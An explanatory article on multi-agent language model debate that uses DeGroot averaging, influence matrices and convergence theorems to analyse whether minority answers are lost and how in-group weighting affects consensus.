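# Do networks of language model agents that average each other's answers lose minority answers, and does in-group bias change that?

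## How groups of language model agents revise a shared answer

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. An agent here is one running copy of such a model, with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. Since 2023, researchers have had groups of agents work on the same question, hoping the group will catch errors that a single agent would miss. In the best-known arrangement, multi-agent debate, each agent answers, reads other agents' answers, and answers again.

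In many debate designs, the agents have identical instructions and compare their work, though some designs assign them opposing sides to defend. As the agents compare, their answers tend to converge. This helps when a mistaken agent reads a good argument and corrects itself, but it can also eliminate an answer that only one agent in five started with, which is occasionally the right one.

### One debate, step by step

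Suppose three agents face an exam question with four options. Each agent first answers alone, writing out some reasoning and then an option. Two choose B and one chooses C. The software running the debate then copies these replies into each agent's next prompt and instructs the agent to consider them and answer again. The agent that chose C gets two arguments for B, and the other two each get one argument for C. Any of them may switch. The software repeats the exchange for a few rounds, and then a vote or a judge (usually another agent that reads the whole discussion) decides the group's answer.

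This procedure goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), by Du and colleagues, which mostly used three agents and two rounds. Its outline has hardly changed. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each agent answers once independently and then revises twice. Each agent keeps its own dialogue history and receives the full text of the others' latest replies, including their explanations. The software then extracts the chosen option from every reply, and researchers often analyse only these option letters, not the arguments.

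Debate designs differ mostly in which agents read each other's answers and in how the debate ends. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies from 2023 to 2025 and found 151 distinct designs. In 72.2% of the designs, every agent reads every other agent's messages. Another 23.2% use a sparser layout, such as a chain, a ring, or a star with one agent in the middle. Agents usually receive messages word for word (86.1%), though some designs summarize them first. Agents revise simultaneously in 47.0% of the designs and take turns in 42.4%. When they take turns, early speakers can anchor later ones.

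The agents decide the final result collectively in 52.3% of the designs, and a judge decides it in 39.1%. Only 97 designs specify a precise final rule. Of those, 46.4% use a majority vote, and 20.6% continue the discussion until all agents agree, so a remaining minority answer prolongs the discussion, usually up to a maximum number of rounds.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) puts the typical group size at about three to ten agents, so one agent changing its answer can easily change the outcome of the vote.

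### Voting once and revising repeatedly

A group can also choose an answer without discussion. In a voting ensemble, the agents answer independently and software selects the most frequent answer. A minority answer may lose the vote, but the agents that gave it don't revise it, because no agent reads another's answer.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) treat a vote without discussion as a debate with zero rounds, so they can compare the group's vote before and after discussion. They ran five agents on seven benchmarks, using two small open-weight models from 2024. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best debate variant 73.8%, and a single vote without debate 76.9%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Most of the benefit of using a group came from voting on several answers.

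Results varied widely around these averages. On arithmetic, a vote over the Qwen agents' first answers was right 99% of the time, while a vote after five rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers was right 67% of the time. On professional medicine questions, every debate variant with the same model beat the plain vote by one to two percentage points. Today's leading models would rarely get such sums wrong, so they probably wouldn't show an arithmetic loss of this size. But the comparison shows that revision can raise or lower accuracy, separately from the effect of voting.

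### The influence graph and its weights

An influence graph represents a group with one point for each agent and an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first agent's answer affects the second agent's next answer. In a debate where every agent reads every other agent's answers, arrows run in both directions between every pair. In a ring, each agent reads only the answers of the agent before it.

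Arrows alone don't distinguish strong influence from weak. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses an unweighted table, with a 1 where an agent sees another's choice and a 0 where it doesn't. The influence matrix, W, replaces the ones with weights. It is a square table in which the entry W_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, so row i lists all the weights agent i gives. The entries in a row are never negative and sum to one, so an agent that gives more weight to one source must give less to another. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, compare the weights to a finite resource that each agent divides between itself and the others. The entry W_ii is agent i's self-weight. An agent with a self-weight of 1 never changes its opinion, and an agent with a self-weight of 0 drops its previous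 opinion and relies only on what it reads.

Papers use different conventions for these weights. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) puts each agent's weights in a column, so its matrix is the transpose of W. The debate system *CortexDebate* (2025) labels each weight in the direction information travels, from speaker to listener. Its weights also have a different meaning, since each one estimates how much debating with that speaker would improve the listener's performance. The system adjusts them as the debate goes on.

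In an ordinary debate between language models, no one sets the weights in W directly. A researcher can estimate them from how answers change or try to impose them. Yazici and colleagues tried to impose them with prompts that told "self-confident" agents to put 80% of the weight on their own previous opinion and "open-minded" agents to put 60% there, with the rest split equally among the agents they could read. This instruction gives an open-minded agent with four neighbours a row of W with one entry of 0.6 and four of 0.1, but whether a model follows it has to be tested.

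### From an answer to a number

Taking a weighted average of agents' answers requires expressing them as numbers. For a yes-or-no issue, the natural choice is a stance between 0 (fully against) and 1 (fully in favour), with 0.5 as neutral. Yazici and colleagues had agents discuss subjects such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work, and a separate language model scored each message with a whole number from −3 (against) to 3 (for). They then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so a mildly favourable message with a score of 1 becomes 0.67. The scale is coarse, with only seven possible values, and it measures the attitude a text expresses, as judged by another model.

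For multiple-choice questions, each agent's answer is usually represented as a probability for every option. Coding A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3 would make B the average of A and C, even though the options have no order. Suppose an agent with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives half its weight to itself and half to an agent with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Its new probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. They still sum to one, and each option's probability is averaged separately, as if the option were its own yes-or-no question.

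Choi and colleagues model an agent's printed answer as a random draw from its underlying probabilities. Two agents that both print B may therefore assign it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and a reader who sees only the letter can't tell them apart. A researcher who has only the letter can code it as probability 1 for that option and 0 for the others, but this treats a hesitant agent as a certain one.

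### The averaging rule

With opinions as numbers and influence as weights, the simplest account of a round of revision is that every agent moves to the weighted average of the opinions it reads, its own included. This is the DeGroot update. If x(t) is the list of all opinions at round t, then

x(t+1) = W x(t),

which for a single agent i in a group of n means

x_i(t+1) = W_i1 x_1(t) + W_i2 x_2(t) + … + W_in x_n(t).

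Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example with three agents in a line. Agents 1 and 3 each read only agent 2, and agent 2 reads both.

| | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Say the question is whether a contract clause is enforceable. Agent 1 starts at 0.9, a fairly confident yes, and the other two start at 0.3. One round goes like this:

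- Agent 1 moves to ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6.
- Agent 2 moves to ⅓ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.5.
- Agent 3 stays at ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.3.

Agent 3's opinion hasn't changed because the only other opinion it reads is the same as its own. In the second round, agent 1's dissent reaches agent 3 through agent 2, and the rule gives 0.55, 0.47 and 0.40. The gap between the highest and lowest opinions has gone from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15. A theorem about repeated averaging guarantees that, with these weights, the gap shrinks towards zero.

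The averaging rule leaves out most of what happens in a debate. It doesn't represent reasons, so a strong argument and a weak one move a reader's opinion by the same amount if they come from the same agent with the same opinion. The weights stay fixed from round to round, and nothing in the equation marks an answer as correct. These omissions make the rule easy to analyse. They are also the obvious places to look for an explanation if language models behave differently.

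The averaging model began as a theory about people. In 1956 the social psychologist John R. P. French proposed a mathematical model of social power, a person's ability to sway a group. Each person in the model moves to the plain average of their own opinion and the opinions of those with power over them. The mathematician Frank Harary, in *A Criterion for Unanimity in French's Theory of Social Power* (1959), worked out when such a group ends in agreement and showed that the problem has the same mathematics as Markov chains in probability theory. The statistician Morris DeGroot arrived at the general form in 1974 while looking for a way for experts with different probability estimates to reach a common one. His version lets the experts weight each other unequally.

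### Two ways to belong to a group

When agents weight each other's answers unequally, the weights can reflect in-group bias, which means giving more weight to an opinion because its holder belongs to one's own group. The term "group" needs a careful definition for software agents.

One way to define groups is by a fixed label, such as the agents' model family, team, or persona (a character or profession that the prompt assigns to them). According to Motger and colleagues, 81.5% of debate designs use the same underlying model for all the agents in a debate and 27.8% mix models (some designs do both in separate experiments). Distinct personas appear in 53.6% of designs. Only 3.3% divide the agents into separate groups for the exchange itself. In one of these, each agent sees the full answers of its own group but only the bare viewpoints of outsiders, which comes close to building in-group bias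 into how the agents communicate.

Alternatively, an agent's group can consist of whichever agents currently agree or nearly agree with it. The classic version is the bounded-confidence rule of Hegselmann and Krause, in which an agent averages only opinions sufficiently close to its own. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) lists this rule among the standard models of opinion change.

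Suppose three agents hold opinions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and each takes an unweighted average of its own opinion and any others within 0.3 of it. The outer two are 0.4 apart, so they ignore each other, while the middle agent counts both. After one round, the opinions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The outer two are now only 0.2 apart, so they count each other, and all three agents reach 0.4 in the next round. If the outer agents had started at 0 and 0.8, none of the three would have moved, because no two would have been within 0.3 of each other.

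With fixed labels, an agent that changes its answer stays on its team, and its teammates still give extra weight to its new answer. When groups are defined by opinion, an agent that changes its answer may also change groups. The weights then depend on the opinions, so W must be recalculated each round and the rule becomes x(t+1) = W(t) x(t). This also makes convergence harder to analyze. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) describes convergence under changing weights as an open challenge, with only sufficient conditions known.

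A minority answer is one that fewer than half of the agents hold at the start. Does repeated revision remove such answers from a group of language model agents? If it does, can agents undo the loss by giving extra weight to answers from their own group, however that group is defined?

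## When repeated averaging must end in agreement

If agents follow the averaging rule exactly, repeated revision removes all disagreement when the influence matrix W is strongly connected and aperiodic. W is strongly connected if every agent can affect every other, directly or through a chain of links. It is aperiodic if the lengths of its cycles, which are chains of links that start and end at the same agent, have no common divisor above one.

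Aperiodicity is usually easy to get. An agent that gives its own answer some weight has a link to itself, which is a cycle of length one, so a single such agent makes a strongly connected group aperiodic. Yazici and colleagues state the condition in this form. In a debate where each agent's prompt includes its own previous answer, agents seem likely to give that answer some weight.

The DeGroot convergence theorem is then as follows. If W is strongly connected and aperiodic, every agent's opinion converges to the same value,

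π_1 x_1(0) + π_2 x_2(0) + … + π_n x_n(0),

whatever the starting opinions x_1(0), …, x_n(0). Here π = (π_1, …, π_n) is the only list of numbers that adds up to one and satisfies πW = π, and all its entries are positive. The entry π_i is agent i's social influence weight, the share of its starting opinion in the final consensus.

In the earlier example of the contract clause, agents 1 and 3 each average their own opinion with agent 2's, and agent 2 averages all three. The equation πW = π becomes

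- π_1 = ½π_1 + ⅓π_2
- π_2 = ½π_1 + ⅓π_2 + ½π_3
- π_3 = ⅓π_2 + ½π_3

The first and last lines make π_1 and π_3 each two-thirds of π_2, so the weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. With starting opinions of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the consensus is 3.3/7, or about 0.47. Agent 1, the only one that started out leaning towards yes, has pulled the others up from 0.3, but all three end up leaning slightly towards no.

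### What gives an agent influence

For a single agent j, the equation πW = π means

π_j = π_1 W_1j + π_2 W_2j + … + π_n W_nj.

An agent's influence is the sum of the weights that agents give it, each multiplied by the influence of the agent giving it. The same weight therefore adds more influence when it comes from an influential agent than from a marginal one. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) equates π, the vector of these influences, with eigenvector centrality, a standard measure of how central a point is in a network.

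An agent's influence also depends on how much weight it gives its own opinion. In *The DeGroot Learning Model*, Wolitzky (2022) gives an example with three agents. Agent 1 weights everyone equally, agent 2 splits its weight equally between itself and agent 1, and agent 3 gives ¾ to itself and ¼ to agent 2. Their social influence weights are 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11, respectively. Agent 3 has as much influence as agent 2, even though agent 1 is the only other agent that gives it any weight, because agent 3 changes its opinion slowly and its starting opinion has longer to influence the others.

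An agent's position in the graph can matter just as much. Suppose five agents form a star, and each gives equal weight to every opinion it reads, including its own. The middle agent averages five opinions and each outer agent averages two. In a two-way graph like this, influence is proportional to those counts, so the middle agent has a weight of 5/13 (38%) and each outer agent has 2/13 (15%). If all five agents read each other equally, each has a weight of 1/5.

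This calculation doesn't depend on which agents are right. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) trace the problem to agents that don't allow for repetition in what they hear. A well-connected agent's opinion reaches the others by several routes, and they count it again each time.

Large groups can still reach an accurate consensus. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) assume that each agent starts with an independent, noisy estimate of the truth. They prove that the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest social influence weight shrinks to zero. This gives little assurance that a debate among five agents will be accurate, because the largest weight is at least 1/5 and copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors.

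### Why the gap closes

The proof follows the gap between the highest and lowest opinions. A weighted average can't be above the highest opinion that goes into it or below the lowest. So the highest opinion in the group never rises, the lowest never falls, and the gap never grows.

Golub and Jackson give an intuition for why the gap between the highest and lowest opinions must shrink. Some agent with the lowest opinion must read an agent with a higher one, and some agent with the highest opinion must read an agent with a lower one. This isn't quite a proof, because the lowest agent could move up while another agent drops into its place, leaving the gap as wide as before.

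Aperiodicity rules this out. Suppose agent k has some self-weight. Any agent's opinion can reach k through a chain of links, stay there for as many rounds as needed, and then travel on to any other agent. So there is some number of rounds, m, after which every agent's opinion contains a share of every starting opinion. Cycles of different lengths can have the same effect without any self-weight. For instance, if an agent lies on one cycle of length 2 and another of length 3, its opinion can return to it after any number of rounds from 2 upwards by combining the two cycles.

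Now let H and L be the highest and lowest starting opinions, and let ε be the smallest share that any starting opinion has in any agent's opinion after m rounds. Every agent's opinion then contains at least a share ε of L, so it can be no higher than εL + (1 − ε)H. It also contains at least a share ε of H, so it can be no lower than εH + (1 − ε)L. Subtracting one bound from the other gives

new gap ≤ (1 − 2ε)(H − L).

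The same argument, with the same ε, applies to each later block of m rounds. The gap therefore shrinks towards zero, and all the opinions converge to one value.

In the contract example, every opinion reaches every agent within two rounds, and the smallest share is 1/6. The bound therefore guarantees that the gap shrinks to at most two-thirds of its size every two rounds. The gap actually shrinks to a quarter of its size, from 0.6 to 0.15, so the bound proves convergence but doesn't predict its speed well.

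The agents agree on a weighted average of their starting opinions. If agent j starts at 1 and everyone else starts at 0, their opinions converge to a common limit, π_j. Because averaging is linear, starting opinions x_1(0), …, x_n(0) lead to agreement on π_1 x_1(0) + … + π_n x_n(0). The weights π_j add up to one because agents that all start at 1 stay there. Each weight is positive because, when only agent j starts at 1, every opinion is at least ε after m rounds, and the lowest opinion never falls.

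The final consensus is the same whether it is calculated from the opinions at round 0 or at round 1. So πx(0) = πx(1) = πWx(0) for all starting opinions x(0), which requires πW = π. The π-weighted average of the opinions therefore never changes. In the contract example it is 3.3/7 at the start and still 3.3/7 after one round, when the opinions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3.

π is the only list of weights that adds up to one and satisfies πW = π. Suppose q also meets both conditions. Then the q-weighted average of the opinions never changes either. Once everyone agrees, both averages equal the consensus, so they must have been equal at the start. This holds for any starting opinions, so q and π must be the same.

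### Agents that swap opinions forever

Suppose four agents are arranged in a ring, and each one repeatedly replaces its opinion with the average of its two neighbours' opinions, giving no weight to its own. If they start at 1, 0, 1, 0, both neighbours of every agent hold the opposite opinion, so the opinions become 0, 1, 0, 1 after one round and return to 1, 0, 1, 0 after two. They alternate this way forever, and the agents never agree.

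The ring is strongly connected, but all its cycles have even length, so it isn't aperiodic. Each agent would have a social influence weight of ¼, and the average opinion stays at 0.5, but the agents never reach that value. From a different start, such as 1, 1, 0, 0, they all reach 0.5 in one round, so a single run that ends in agreement wouldn't prove that agents in a ring always agree.

The swapping stops if just agent 1 averages its own opinion equally with those of its two neighbours. Its social influence weight becomes 3/9 and the others have 2/9 each, so starting from 1, 0, 1, 0, all four converge to 5/9. The swapping also stops if the original four agents revise one after another, each using the latest answers. One pass around the ring then cuts the gap from 1 to 0.5.

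Self-weight is sufficient here but not necessary. Golub and Jackson give an example in which agent 1 averages agents 2 and 3, agent 2 copies agent 1, and agent 3 copies agent 2. No agent has self-weight, but the graph has one cycle of length 2 and another of length 3, and the group converges with social influence weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. If agent 3 copies agent 1 instead, every cycle has even length and the opinions can alternate forever.

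One published version of the theorem gets this condition wrong. In *Consensus in Models for Opinion Dynamics with Generalized-Bias*, Paz, Rocha and colleagues (2024) explain that each agent must have some self-influence, but their formal Theorem 1 requires only that each agent give some neighbour a weight below one. This excludes two agents that copy each other, since both weights are one, but it allows a ring of four in which every agent gives each neighbour a weight of ½. Agents in that ring that start at 1, 0, 1, 0 never agree, so the condition has to be self-weight, as in their text, or aperiodicity.

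### Closed groups

Strong connection fails most obviously when two groups don't read each other. Suppose agents 1 and 2 start at 0.9 and 0.7, and each averages its own opinion with the other's, giving both equal weight. Agents 3 and 4 start at 0.3 and 0.1 and do the same. The first pair settles at 0.8 and the second at 0.2, and neither changes again.

Each pair is a closed group, meaning that its members can all affect one another and give no weight to anyone outside. A single agent with a self-weight of 1 is also a closed group. Agents outside the closed groups give weight to members of those groups, directly or through other agents, and the groups determine their final opinions. For example, a fifth agent that keeps half its weight for itself and gives a quarter each to agents 1 and 3 ends at 0.5, between the two camps, whatever its starting opinion.

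If agent 3 moves just 1% of its weight to agent 1, agents 3 and 4 no longer form a closed group, because agent 3 now reads an outsider. Agents 1 and 2 still read only each other, so all five agents converge to 0.8. Convergence may be slow, but the starting opinions of agents 3, 4 and 5 do not affect the final value. If agent 1 had instead moved 1% of its weight to agent 3, all five would have converged to 0.2.

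Proskurnikov and Tempo state the general rule that a network reaches consensus from every start if and only if it has exactly one closed group and that group is aperiodic. Strong connection is the special case in which the closed group contains everyone. If there are several closed groups and all are aperiodic, opinions still settle, but each closed group can settle on a different value.

Some sources do not clearly distinguish between these two conditions. *A Constraint Opinion Model* (2025) illustrates the theorem with two agents. Agent 1 keeps all its weight, and agent 2 gives 0.8 of its weight to agent 1. The paper describes this matrix as strongly connected, but agent 2 cannot affect agent 1. The agents still reach consensus under the general rule, because agent 1 is the only closed group. If agent 1 starts at 0.3 and agent 2 at 0.9, agent 2 moves to 0.42, then to 0.324, and continues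 towards 0.3.

Whether a group with fixed weights eventually agrees depends only on which weights are zero. For this purpose, a link with a weight of 0.001 counts as much as one with a weight of 0.5. The sizes of the nonzero weights affect which value the group agrees on and how long agreement takes.

### How many rounds agreement takes

The theorem describes the limit after many rounds, but most debates stop after a few, so the speed of convergence matters too. The eigenvalues of W determine that speed. An eigenvalue is the factor by which W multiplies a pattern of opinions without otherwise changing it. Agreement is one such pattern, and its eigenvalue is 1 because agents that already agree don't change their opinions. The other patterns are forms of disagreement, and the slowest to fade is the one whose eigenvalue has the largest modulus (its size, ignoring the sign). This is the second-largest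 eigenvalue of W, λ_2.

In the contract example, the slowest pattern has agent 1 above the consensus and agent 3 equally far below it. Each round halves both distances, so |λ_2| = ½. More generally, the time it takes for disagreement to halve is

ln 2 / (−ln |λ_2|),

and with |λ_2| = ½ this is exactly one round. The gap of 0.6 did indeed fall to 0.3 and then 0.15. With other starting opinions, faster-fading patterns can make the first few rounds look different. Yazici and colleagues compare this formula with halving times measured in groups of language model agents and find a close match.

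The self-weights of 60% and 80% in the prompts give a sense of the range. The table assumes that each agent follows its instruction exactly and splits the remaining weight equally among the agents it reads.

| Group | Self-weight | Modulus of λ_2 | Halving time in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, all reading all | 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 5 agents, all reading all | 0.8 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| 20 agents, all reading all | 0.8 | 0.79 | 2.9 |
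| 20 agents in a ring, each reading two neighbours | 0.8 | 0.99 | 70 |

Five agents with a self-weight of 0.8 would still have about 56% of their initial disagreement after two rounds, since 0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.56. In the ring of twenty, a debate of ordinary length would barely reduce the slowest-fading pattern, in which one side of the ring leans one way and the opposite side leans the other. In the ring of four without self-weight, the alternating pattern never fades, because one of the eigenvalues is −1, which has a modulus of 1.

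Groups that mostly read their own members are also slow to agree with each other. If two groups each agree internally and every agent gives 1% of its weight to the other group, each round closes 2% of the gap between the groups, 1% from each side. |λ_2| is therefore at least 0.98, and halving the gap takes about 34 rounds. According to Golub and Jackson, research on convergence speed commonly finds that insular societies converge more slowly than cohesive ones.

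They also point out that how quickly a group agrees has nothing to do with how accurate its answer is. If every agent gives all its weight to one agent, the group agrees after a single round on that agent's initial answer, whether or not it is accurate.

### Weights that fade over time

So far W has stayed the same in every round. If the weights change, as they do when they depend on current opinions, the agents may fail to agree even if no weight between them is ever zero.

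Take the two internally agreed groups again. Suppose the weight that each member of the first group gives to the second, plus the weight that each member of the second gives to the first, comes to ½ in round 1, ¼ in round 2, ⅛ in round 3, and 2^−t in round t. Each round closes that fraction of the remaining gap. The share of the gap that is left after each round is

- ½ = 0.5 after round 1
- ½ × ¾ = 0.375 after round 2
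- ½ × ¾ × ⅞ ≈ 0.328 after round 3

and so on. The product levels off at about 0.289. The groups never stop listening to each other, but 29% of their original gap remains forever.

Fading weights don't always have this effect. If the total is ½ in round 1, ⅓ in round 2, ¼ in round 3 and so on, the share of the gap remaining after each round is ½, then ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, then ¼. It falls to 1% after 99 rounds and keeps shrinking toward zero. The outcomes differ because ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, while ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1.

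*On Backward Product of Stochastic Matrices* (Touri and Nedić, 2011) turns this into a general requirement called the infinite flow property. For every way of dividing the agents into two sets, the total weight that the sets give to each other's opinions must add up to infinity over all rounds. Otherwise, the agents never agree for some starting opinions.

Wolitzky describes a variant of the model in which weights fade like this as agents come to rely more on their own opinions, perhaps because they realise that they keep hearing the same information. Each agent moves only a fraction of the way towards the weighted average, and the fraction shrinks over time. Whether disagreement survives depends on how quickly the fraction shrinks. If it shrinks fast enough, an agent can keep part of its starting opinion for good.

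Infinite flow doesn't guarantee agreement. Two agents that copy each other in every round have infinite flow between them, but they swap opinions forever. Touri and Nedić exclude this case by requiring infinite flow even when the set of agents changes from round to round. If the set follows one opinion as it moves between agent 1 and agent 2, the other opinion never mixes with it, so the flow is zero. This stricter requirement is also necessary for agreement, and it is sufficient when every column of W sums to one as well as every row, but not in general. *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling* (2019) reports that no condition is known to be both necessary and sufficient for all changing weights.

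The conditions for agreement are simpler when influence is mutual. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, describe a result for a version of the model in which opinions change continuously. If the weights two agents give each other always stay within a fixed ratio, so that neither can influence the other while ignoring it, opinions always settle. Any two agents whose weights on each other add up to infinity over time end in agreement. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* gives a similar result for opinions that change in rounds, where agents linked by such weights, directly or through other agents, end in agreement. Under this kind of mutual influence, two groups can disagree permanently only if the total weight they give each other over time is finite.

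## What it means for a minority answer to be lost

Repeated averaging brings all the agents to one value, but that leaves open what happens to an answer that only one of them gave. The answer can be lost in several senses:

- Loss of dissent: no agent holds the minority answer any longer.
- Loss of the decision: the group's final answer is a different one.
- Loss of influence: the minority's starting opinions have no effect on the final value.

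A minority answer can lose the group's decision while an agent still holds it, as when five agents vote four to one without any discussion. It can also win the decision after every agent has dropped it, if a judge reads the whole debate and picks that answer.

### Averaging with a cut-off

Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, and an agent answers yes when its opinion is above 0.5. If averaging brings all the agents to a shared opinion below 0.5, they all answer no. A minority that began with yes has then lost the decision, and no agent still dissents. If the shared opinion is above 0.5, the minority has won everyone over. The group can't stay split, apart from the borderline case of exactly 0.5. The minority always has some influence on the shared opinion, because every agent's social influence weight π_i is positive in a strongly connected group.

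If five agents all weight each other equally, and four start at 0 and one at 1, they converge to 0.2, so all five answer no. The dissenter has still moved the group from 0 to 0.2. The final yes or no doesn't show this shift, but it matters if the group is meant to estimate a risk, because a 20% chance of an accident calls for more precautions than no chance.

The dissenter may take several rounds to give in. If each agent gives its own opinion a weight of 0.8 and each of the others a weight of 0.05, the dissenter's opinion falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.65, 0.54 and 0.45 over four rounds. It answers yes until the fourth round, so if the debate stopped after three, there would still be a dissenting vote even though the group was heading for unanimity.

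The outcome also depends on how confident the agents are at the start. If the four agents that answer no start at 0.4 instead of 0, the average is 0.52 and all five end up answering yes, even though the one agent that was certain of yes has no more influence than any other.

Unequal weights can have the same effect when everyone is certain. Suppose the five agents form a star, and the agent in the middle, the hub, starts at 1 while the other four start at 0. The hub gives itself a weight of 0.6 and each outer agent 0.1. Each outer agent splits its weight equally between itself and the hub. The hub's influence then satisfies

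π_hub = 0.6 π_hub + 0.5 (1 − π_hub),

which gives π_hub = 5/9. After one round the hub is at 0.6 and the others are at 0.5. After two rounds they are at 0.56 and 0.55, and they all converge to 5/9, or about 0.556. The lone dissenter wins. If one of the outer agents had been the dissenter instead, the group would have ended at 1/9.

### Averaging, copying and following the majority

Language model agents usually output an option rather than a number, and averaging is only one way to model how they revise it. If each agent starts certain of its option, averaging gives each option a final probability equal to the total influence of the agents that started with it. Choosing the most probable option therefore always selects the one whose initial supporters have the most total influence.

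Agents could also copy each other at random. In the voter model from probability theory, an agent adopts the answer of a randomly chosen agent that it reads. Suppose every agent does this in each round, and agent i picks agent j with probability W_ij. If 1 stands for holding a certain answer and 0 for not holding it, agent i's expected value after copying is the same weighted average as in the DeGroot update. The total influence of the agents holding the answer therefore stays the same on average. On a strongly connected, aperiodic graph, all the agents eventually agree, and this total ends at 1 if they agree on the answer in question and 0 if they agree on another. So the probability that they all end up with an answer equals the total influence of the agents that held it at the start.

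A lone dissenter among five equal agents therefore converts all the others in one run out of five. The average result over many runs is 0.2, the same as with averaging, but no single run ends at 0.2.

Or each agent could adopt the most common answer among those it reads, including its own, and keep its own in a tie. When every agent reads every other, this removes a minority answer after one round. In a sparse graph, a minority answer can survive if the agents holding it are neighbours. Suppose five agents sit in a ring and each reads itself and its two neighbours. If agents 1 and 2 hold C and the others hold B, agents 1 and 2 each see two Cs and one B, so they keep C. Agents 3 and 5 each see two Bs and one C, so they keep B, and the answers never change. If agents 1 and 3 hold C instead, neither has a neighbour that holds C, and C disappears after two rounds.

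| Starting position | Averaging, then picking the top option | Copying at random | Following the local majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone equally, one dissenter | Minority loses | Minority wins 20% of runs | Minority gone after one round |
| The star above, dissenter in the middle | Minority wins | Minority wins 56% of runs | Minority gone after one round |
| Ring of five with equal weights, two dissenters side by side | Minority loses | Minority wins 40% of runs | Minority survives but loses the vote 3 to 2 |

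Minority answers survive in the ring under majority rule because an agent that sees two matching answers and one different answer ignores the different one. An averaging agent would move part of the way towards it.

### A model in which debate is neutral

Choi and colleagues model each agent as having a positive number for every option, which works like a tally of votes it has already seen. To answer, the agent uses its tally to draw a list of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over lists that sum to one), then draws an option using those probabilities. Averaged over these draws, its chance of giving an option is that option's share of the tally. With a tally of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, the chance of a correct answer is 0.6. The agent then adds one to the tally for each answer it reads, including its own.

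Suppose five identical agents start with this tally and all read each other. If c of them print the correct answer, everyone's belief in it becomes (3 + c)/10, which ranges from 0.3 to 0.8. On average three of the five print the correct answer, so the expected belief is 0.6, the same as before.

In general, suppose an agent's tally adds up to S, its belief in the correct answer is p, and it reads n answers. If the agents it reads also have an average belief of p, it can expect np correct answers, and its expected new belief is

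(Sp + np)/(S + n) = p.

A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its current value, is called a martingale. Identical agents that all read each other always meet the condition, because they start with the same tally and add the same answers to it. Debate may lead them towards the truth or away from it, but it doesn't change their expected correctness.

A majority vote is more accurate than a single agent in this example. If five independent agents are each right with probability 0.6, a majority of them is right 68.3% of the time. If the agents vote after one round of debate instead, the figure drops to 66.7%, because their answers all depend on the same first-round answers. Voting only helps here because the correct answer is the most likely one. If each agent were more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the correct one, adding voters would make the wrong result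 more likely.

Two models can both keep average correctness constant and still leave very different amounts of dissent. With random copying, every run ends in unanimity. In the tally model, the probability that two agents' printed answers differ starts at 0.48 and levels off at about 0.42. Each new round of answers changes the growing tally less, so the agents never become certain.

The neutrality condition can fail when agents don't all read each other. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, each reading itself and its two neighbours. All start with a tally of 1 out of 2 for the correct answer, and only agent 1 prints the correct answer. Agents 1, 2 and 4 each read one correct answer out of three, so their belief in it becomes 2/5. Agent 3 reads none, so its belief falls to 1/5. The agents that agent 3 reads, itself included, now have an average belief of 1/3, so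 agent 3's expected belief after the next round is 1/4, up from 1/5.

Agent 3's belief is therefore no longer a martingale. Its expected gain is offset by agents 2 and 4, whose expected beliefs fall from 0.4 to 0.375, so the group's average is expected to stay at 0.35 after the next round. That average can drift only if some agents have more readers than others or weight what they read differently. The hub of a star network, for example, could pull the group towards or away from the truth, depending on how well informed it is.

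### How well the experiments fit

The experiments by Choi and colleagues support neutrality on some tasks but not others. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average accuracy of the five individual agents hardly changed over five rounds on professional medicine (80.2% in both the first and the last round) or sentence completion (79.0% to 78.7%). On formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic it fell from 54% to 49%, but a single agent working alone scored 81%, so most of the loss seems to have come in the first exchange, before the measurements began.

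They also tested the martingale property more directly by repeating the next round of a debate five times from the same position. On formal logic with a sparse layout, average accuracy changed by between 0.5 and 2.3 percentage points, close to the zero change expected under a martingale.

The comparison between debating and voting has held up better than the exact model. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods scored within about 1.5 points of each other on four benchmarks. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran more than 5,500 debates and controls with 23 small models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. When both methods generated the same number of answers, debate matched or did worse than a vote over repeated samples and used 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

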